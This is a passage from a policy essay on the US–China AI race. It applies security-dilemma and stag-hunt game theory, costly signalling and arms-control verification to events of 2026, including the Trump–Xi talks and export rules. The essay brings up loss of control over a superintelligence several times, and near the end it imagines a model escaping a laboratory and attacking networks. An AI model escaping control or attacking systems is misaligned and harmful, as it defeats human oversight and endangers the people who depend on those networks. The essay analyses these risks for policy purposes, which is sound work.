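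Advocates of racing have made it hard for rivals to believe that the United States is only seeking security. Katzke and Futerman observe that Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" gives China and Russia clear reason to worry. Amodei is a company executive and doesn't speak for the government, but Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has also announced that it wants "global AI dominance". In September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). That wording probably makes it harder for Chinese analysts to tell an ordinary software contract from a bid for world domination.

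Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, behaviour that doesn't fit a determined race. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably conclude that American policy is confused.

### How a decisive advantage changes the problem

If the first premise is true, two security seekers may race even though neither wants to dominate anyone. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival would build, because that is the smaller risk. China could reason the same way about the United States.

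China's motives still matter because they affect whether American restraint could lower the 20 per cent figure. If the figure reflects Chinese fear, visible American restraint might push it below 10 per cent, which would make restraint the safer choice. If it reflects greed, restraint would leave it unchanged or raise it. Race advocates who say "China will race anyway" are claiming that restraint would not change the figure, but they have offered little evidence for this.

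The example also makes racing look better than it is, because it leaves out war. An AI that could defeat a nuclear deterrent would threaten the survival of every other nuclear power, so even a security-seeking rival might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman say a state can avoid a serious risk of attack only if its rivals don't grasp what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. If rivals think they can win, the leader has no assurance of victory. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that war would follow, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to strike a nuclear-armed country over software. But they think a visible intelligence explosion could change that.

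How much of this applies depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible. According to Katzke and Futerman, such an advantage would require a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual one, and would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect spies to erase any lead. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to impose its will on Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger. If these doubts are right, the Pacific Ocean and nuclear arsenals still favour defence, and a state can safely wait and learn more about its rival.

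### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman's main claim is that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for the Stag Hunt. They illustrate it with the following payoffs, shown here for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If p is again the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9. On these numbers a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

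That result depends on the payoff of 0 for being at a rival's mercy. Katzke and Futerman say that a security-seeking state ranks this among the worst outcomes, yet they score it only one point below a mutual race. If we change the 0 to −100, p has to be above about 0.93. If a mutual race is nearly as disastrous, at −90, the threshold drops to about 0.56. So the case for restraint gets much stronger if leaders believe that racing is almost as dangerous as losing, and not only that mutual restraint would be good.

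The paper also assumes that states are rational, well informed about superintelligence and interested mainly in survival. The last assumption may not hold for a greedy state. In another invented example, such a state values mutual restraint at 10, winning with the AI under control at 30, and defeat or loss of control at 0. It has a half chance of winning a race against an equal and is certain to win if its rival holds back. Whether it races then depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of the AI.

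| Chance that the winner loses control | What the greedy state does |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Prefers a race to mutual restraint |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Prefers mutual restraint, but races if its rival holds back |
| Above 2/3 | Holds back if it expects its rival to |

A security seeker that values victory at only 10 is in the bottom row at any risk above zero. Danger can therefore persuade a greedy state to show restraint, but only if the risk is high, and in the middle row the state would sign an agreement and then cheat. In his interview with 澎湃新闻, Miailhe uses a 20 per cent estimate of the risk of catastrophe, which he attributes to leading AI scientists. A greedy government that took this as the chance of losing control would still race in this example.

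So what leaders believe about the risk may matter as much as what they want. Trump said in Ireland that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". A president who believes in the prize but not the danger doesn't see himself as being in a trust dilemma, even if his aims are peaceful. On the published evidence, the *Qiushi* essay by 青原 comes closer than Trump's remark to the beliefs that Katzke and Futerman's argument requires. But Trump's position has moved. According to jacquesthibs, by 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump was saying that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

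### Companies and the single state actor

This section has so far treated the United States and China as single players, but private companies build most of the systems in question. Their motives include profit and scientific ambition, and American companies would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry. A company could be racing for money while its government wanted only security, and a foreign observer would see the same data centres whatever the motive.

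Companies also influence what governments fear. Rendall and colleagues say much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. Citing Snyder, they compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress" (quoted in Mateusz). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was still calling for measures to "slow geopolitical rivals" in August 2026.

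Yet a month later Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, and the president responded by pointing to China. The industry no longer controls the race story, although it may have helped create it.

Washington has less power over its companies than Beijing does. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that it can't set production targets or direct investment as Beijing can. Zhou describes a divided American government, with the Treasury exploring stakes of about 5 per cent in leading AI companies while the Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A government's aims still matter to Glaser's theory, because the government could join the race or restrain it. The main problem is that its companies' behaviour is a poor guide to those aims. Zhipu's self-training model, for example, might reflect Party strategy or just Zhipu's.

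### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that competition over AI doesn't meet the usual scholarly definition of an arms race, in which rivals rapidly increase their military spending or forces. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He still worried that militaries would cut corners on testing for fear of falling behind.

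His objection has force against anyone who treats all AI progress in China as rearmament, since a country can also buy computers to run hospitals. It has less force against a government project aimed at military dominance, which critics thought the commission was proposing. "Arms race" would be a fair name for that, even if most of the spending were officially civilian.

A critic whom Mateusz quotes prefers the term "suicide race", arguing that both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. The term is based on the assumption that nobody could control the winning system, which is the opposite of the assumption behind "whoever wins AI wins".

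## Whether costly signals could slow an AI race

A government that wanted to calm its rival in an AI race would need to make a sacrifice that a greedy state would be unwilling to make. Building an AI safety institute wouldn't qualify, however much it cost, because a greedy government with the same budget could build one too.

In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signalling theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They distinguish four ways to make a signal costly. A government can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, accept a sunk cost that it never gets back, accept a recurring cost for as long as a policy lasts, or accept an upfront cost and recover some of it later. In one of their cases, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company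 had released a similar product, which they treat as a costly signal of restraint.

That seems right as evidence of commercial caution, but a company could delay a chatbot and still want democracies to have military superiority, as its head later did. The four categories describe how a signal is costly to the sender, while Glaser's theory depends on which type of state would refuse to send it. Applying his test to the AI policies below is an inference from the theory.

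### Why AI is hard to inspect

Inspectors can learn roughly what a country could do with its missiles by counting them. Counting AI chips shows only how much computing a country has, because the same chips can train a medical model or a targeting system, and one model may do both jobs.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. AI's civilian and military uses look alike, and it runs through so much of the economy and the armed forces that a thorough inspection would expose secrets about both. Nuclear technology has narrower uses. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces, so governments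 could tolerate inspectors there. Inspectors checking an AI model might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it.

AI also makes civilian equipment quicker to convert to military use. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the combatants turned commercial drones into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect that retraining a model could cut such conversions from months to hours. They point out that a warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so it could look like a cargo ship.

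A costly signal can fail if sending it also exposes secrets. In the earlier invented example, a security seeker lost 1 by signalling, a greedy state lost 5, and each gained 3 from being trusted. Suppose the signal is to accept inspections, and inspections also leak secrets worth 3 to either type. The security seeker would now lose 4 to gain 3, so both types would refuse, and a rival couldn't tell from the refusal which type it faced.

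Policy can make weapons easier to recognise. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened silos in remote places, so that they would survive an attack, while the civilian space programmes kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Anyone could then tell the two apart, although neither government had made the change to help inspectors.

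Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to create such differences on purpose, through an "AI cartel". Its members might require military AI to carry a verifiable watermark, run on distinct hardware or stay on isolated networks. They might also deny military AI technology to countries that refused the rules. Companies might join for fear of losing markets. American chemical firms, for example, took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

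The watermark is the weakest of these ideas. It identifies systems that their owner has declared to be military, and a state planning a surprise would leave it off. The silos worked better because the armed forces had their own reason to use them. Isolated networks may also be more promising, since a military that fears hackers would want them anyway.

In a note, Vaynman and Volpe set demanding conditions for the cartel: cheating must bring only small, brief advantages, and the first state to reach AGI must not be able to eliminate its adversaries. The proposal therefore fails if a decisive strategic advantage is possible.

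### What each step would cost

| Step | Cost to a security seeker | Extra cost to a greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Promising not to seek dominance | Almost none | Embarrassment if others catch it breaking the promise |
| Publishing safety standards | Slower products | None, unless the standards bind military projects |
| Sharing safety research | Some commercial advantage | More, if the research also makes AI more capable |
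| Accepting verified limits on training | Slower progress and some exposed secrets | The lead it hoped to use |
| Releasing model weights | Revenue, and a risk of misuse by others | Exclusive use of that model |

Public promises are the least informative, because a secret programme can break them without anyone noticing. The United States is also poorly placed to reassure rivals after its talk of dominance. In his chapter of the RAND volume, Karl Mueller advises a country leading the race not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He concedes that Washington has little influence on expectations compared with companies that exaggerate to attract investors.

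Safety standards mostly protect a country's own citizens and customers. A greedy government wants its hospitals and power grid to keep working as much as a security-seeking one does, so adopting such standards reveals little about its motives. Standards would reveal more if they also applied to military laboratories and foreigners could verify compliance.

Both types of state can gain from sharing safety research, since neither wants its rival to lose control of a powerful system. Sharing is therefore weak evidence of a state's motives. It could also make a race more likely. The greedy state in the earlier example preferred a race to mutual restraint once the winner's chance of losing control fell below one third, so research that cut that chance from 40 to 20 per cent would make it prefer racing. This is a poor reason to withhold safety research, because a frightened state may race anyway,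 and everyone is then better off if its systems are safe.

Limits on how much computing power developers may use to train a model would be the most informative step on the list if both sides could verify them. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records showing how the training run had produced it. Inspectors would check a sample of the chips, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. Shavit designed the system to keep models and data confidential, which would ease the problem of leaked secrets. The system would not detect a developer who used better algorithms to get more out of the permitted computing power.

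The value of the signal also depends on who is ahead. Any state that trails in AI, whether greedy or security-seeking, would like the leader to slow down, so a Chinese proposal for limits reveals less about motives than an American one would. China could make its offer more informative by opening its data centres to inspection first.

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't take them back once thousands of people have downloaded them. A leader that wants to dominate would be very reluctant to do this. But a company that trails may release weights to undercut the leader's prices, and any developer can release one model while keeping a better one. A security seeker may also refuse to release weights because it fears that terrorists would use the model, so other states could mistake the more cautious government for the greedier one.

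A state could also try to signal modest aims by deliberately leaving its AI data centres exposed to attack. A government planning to dominate others would be risking its whole plan, while one with modest aims would have less to fear from giving a rival the power to stop it. Mueller lists this among the options for reassurance but doubts that it is practical. The American industry is large, has many spare parts and belongs mostly to private firms, which would be unlikely to agree to the exposure.

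### What the two governments did in autumn 2026

Washington lets Nvidia sell China its H200 chip under licence. The sales are at most weak evidence that the United States isn't a greedy state. A state seeking domination should be reluctant to sell computing power to its main rival, but Nvidia wants the revenue, and Washington has kept the best chips back. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H200 the most advanced chip that China could buy. He also described "a paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, which he put down to China's effort to build its own chips. Washington has therefore given up little so far. The lack of orders also reveals little about China's motives, since any government would hesitate to depend on a supply that its rival could cut off.

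In November the United States tightened a different control. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The new rule requires a licence for chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The official aim is to stop buyers from getting around the existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

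The United States would adopt this rule whether it feared Chinese weapons or wanted to dominate China. An administration worried mainly about Congress might adopt it too, since Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight. Beijing can therefore learn almost nothing about American motives from the rule, but the rule can still make Beijing more afraid. Mueller warns that foreign audiences can nearly always find some action that fits the suspicions they already hold. This rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

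China's plans for regulation are similarly ambiguous. Its economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, 2026). But the Communist Party has ample domestic reasons to want control over a technology that hundreds of millions of citizens talk to. The standards would be better evidence of restraint if they delayed a model that Chinese companies were competing to finish, such as Zhipu's self-training model.

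Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that month. Six countries did, including France and Canada, along with ten companies. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes a text that promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits. A greedy state could have signed that without giving up much, so refusing to sign isn't a sign of greed. Trump opposes global AI rules, and China has proposed its own world AI organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed although their government did not, which is another reason not to treat a company's signal as its country's.

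### The Trump–Xi talks

The talks between Trump and Xi produced more than the Paris Call did, but they set no limits. During Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two sides used different terms for the subject. The White House said the leaders had settled on "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence".

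Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said they still agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

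A promise to keep a human involved in decisions to use force is worth having, because a war started by a machine's mistake is bad for everyone. But it reveals little about motives, since a greedy leader also wants to avoid accidental wars, and a human can still approve an invasion. The promise would also be hard to verify, because an army could remove the human by changing a software setting. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that military AI should keep a record of its reasoning that auditors can follow, and something like this would make the promise more credible.

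Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved when Trump and Xi parted. Bessent denied any conflict between the agreement and the competition. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Security-seeking and greedy governments would both give that reason for wanting to be ahead.

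### The case against AI arms control

Some analysts think Washington should stop seeking agreements altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours AI arms control for two reasons: it is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down, and it intends to cheat, knowing that American law will hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party ignores it at home. They compare such cheating with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

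They add that nobody could verify such a treaty. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing, and to develop AI as fast as possible. (By their own account, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this passage.)

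They largely agree with Vaynman and Volpe on verification, and they are right that counting AI systems like warheads would fail. Their objection about cheating applies even if China isn't greedy, because a security-seeking China that expected the United States to cheat might cheat first out of fear. Outsiders could see American compliance more easily than Chinese compliance, so Washington would face a greater risk of being cheated.

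The rest of the argument depends on China's motives. Dodge and Hochberg write that China's intentions are clear, citing its military investment and its planning for an invasion of Taiwan. This evidence supports deterring an invasion, but a state could invest in its military and plan an invasion without wanting to dominate the world through AI. If China is mainly afraid, denying it computing power while racing ahead is about the most frightening policy available, and Dodge and Hochberg don't weigh that drawback.

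Their own policy also needs some of the verification they call impossible. They say nobody can inspect or cap computing time, but a ban on selling and renting chips to China works only if someone knows where the chips are and who is using them. They admit that enforcement is imperfect. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Denial is easier than a treaty in one respect, because an exporter can refuse a sale without sending inspectors into China. But they cite estimates that the West's advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. After that, Washington might face a China that makes its own chips, allows no inspections and remembers the embargo.

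### Cooperation without trust

Even a government convinced that its rival was greedy would have reason to cooperate on some safety measures, such as the incident channel. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American networks, both governments would want to know quickly that Beijing had not ordered the attack. Exchanging ways to test models would also make sense, because each side can partly check what it receives. Chinese engineers, for example, can try an American test on their own models. Mueller also recommends a dialogue on common risks because it might make the present situation more tolerable to both rivals.

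These measures meet several of Dodge and Hochberg's objections. If one state breaks its word and fails to report an incident, its rival has not disarmed in the meantime. Neither side has to slow down, so China gains no time to catch up, and neither side needs inspectors. The measures don't fully meet the objection about the spread of knowledge. Dodge and Hochberg point out that some of the technology and trained staff from the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s ended up in other countries' weapons programmes. A test that shows how a model could help with a cyberattack might also teach someone to carry one out, so the two governments would have to choose carefully what they shared.

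Such cooperation has little effect on the race because it doesn't require either state to slow down, but it can help prepare for limits. Rivals could develop verification tools together without trusting each other, since each could examine the tools for tricks. In the invented example, even a security seeker refused when inspections leaked secrets worth 3. If better tools cut the leak to 1, a security seeker would lose 2 to gain 3 and would accept. A greedy state would still refuse because it would lose 6 by accepting.
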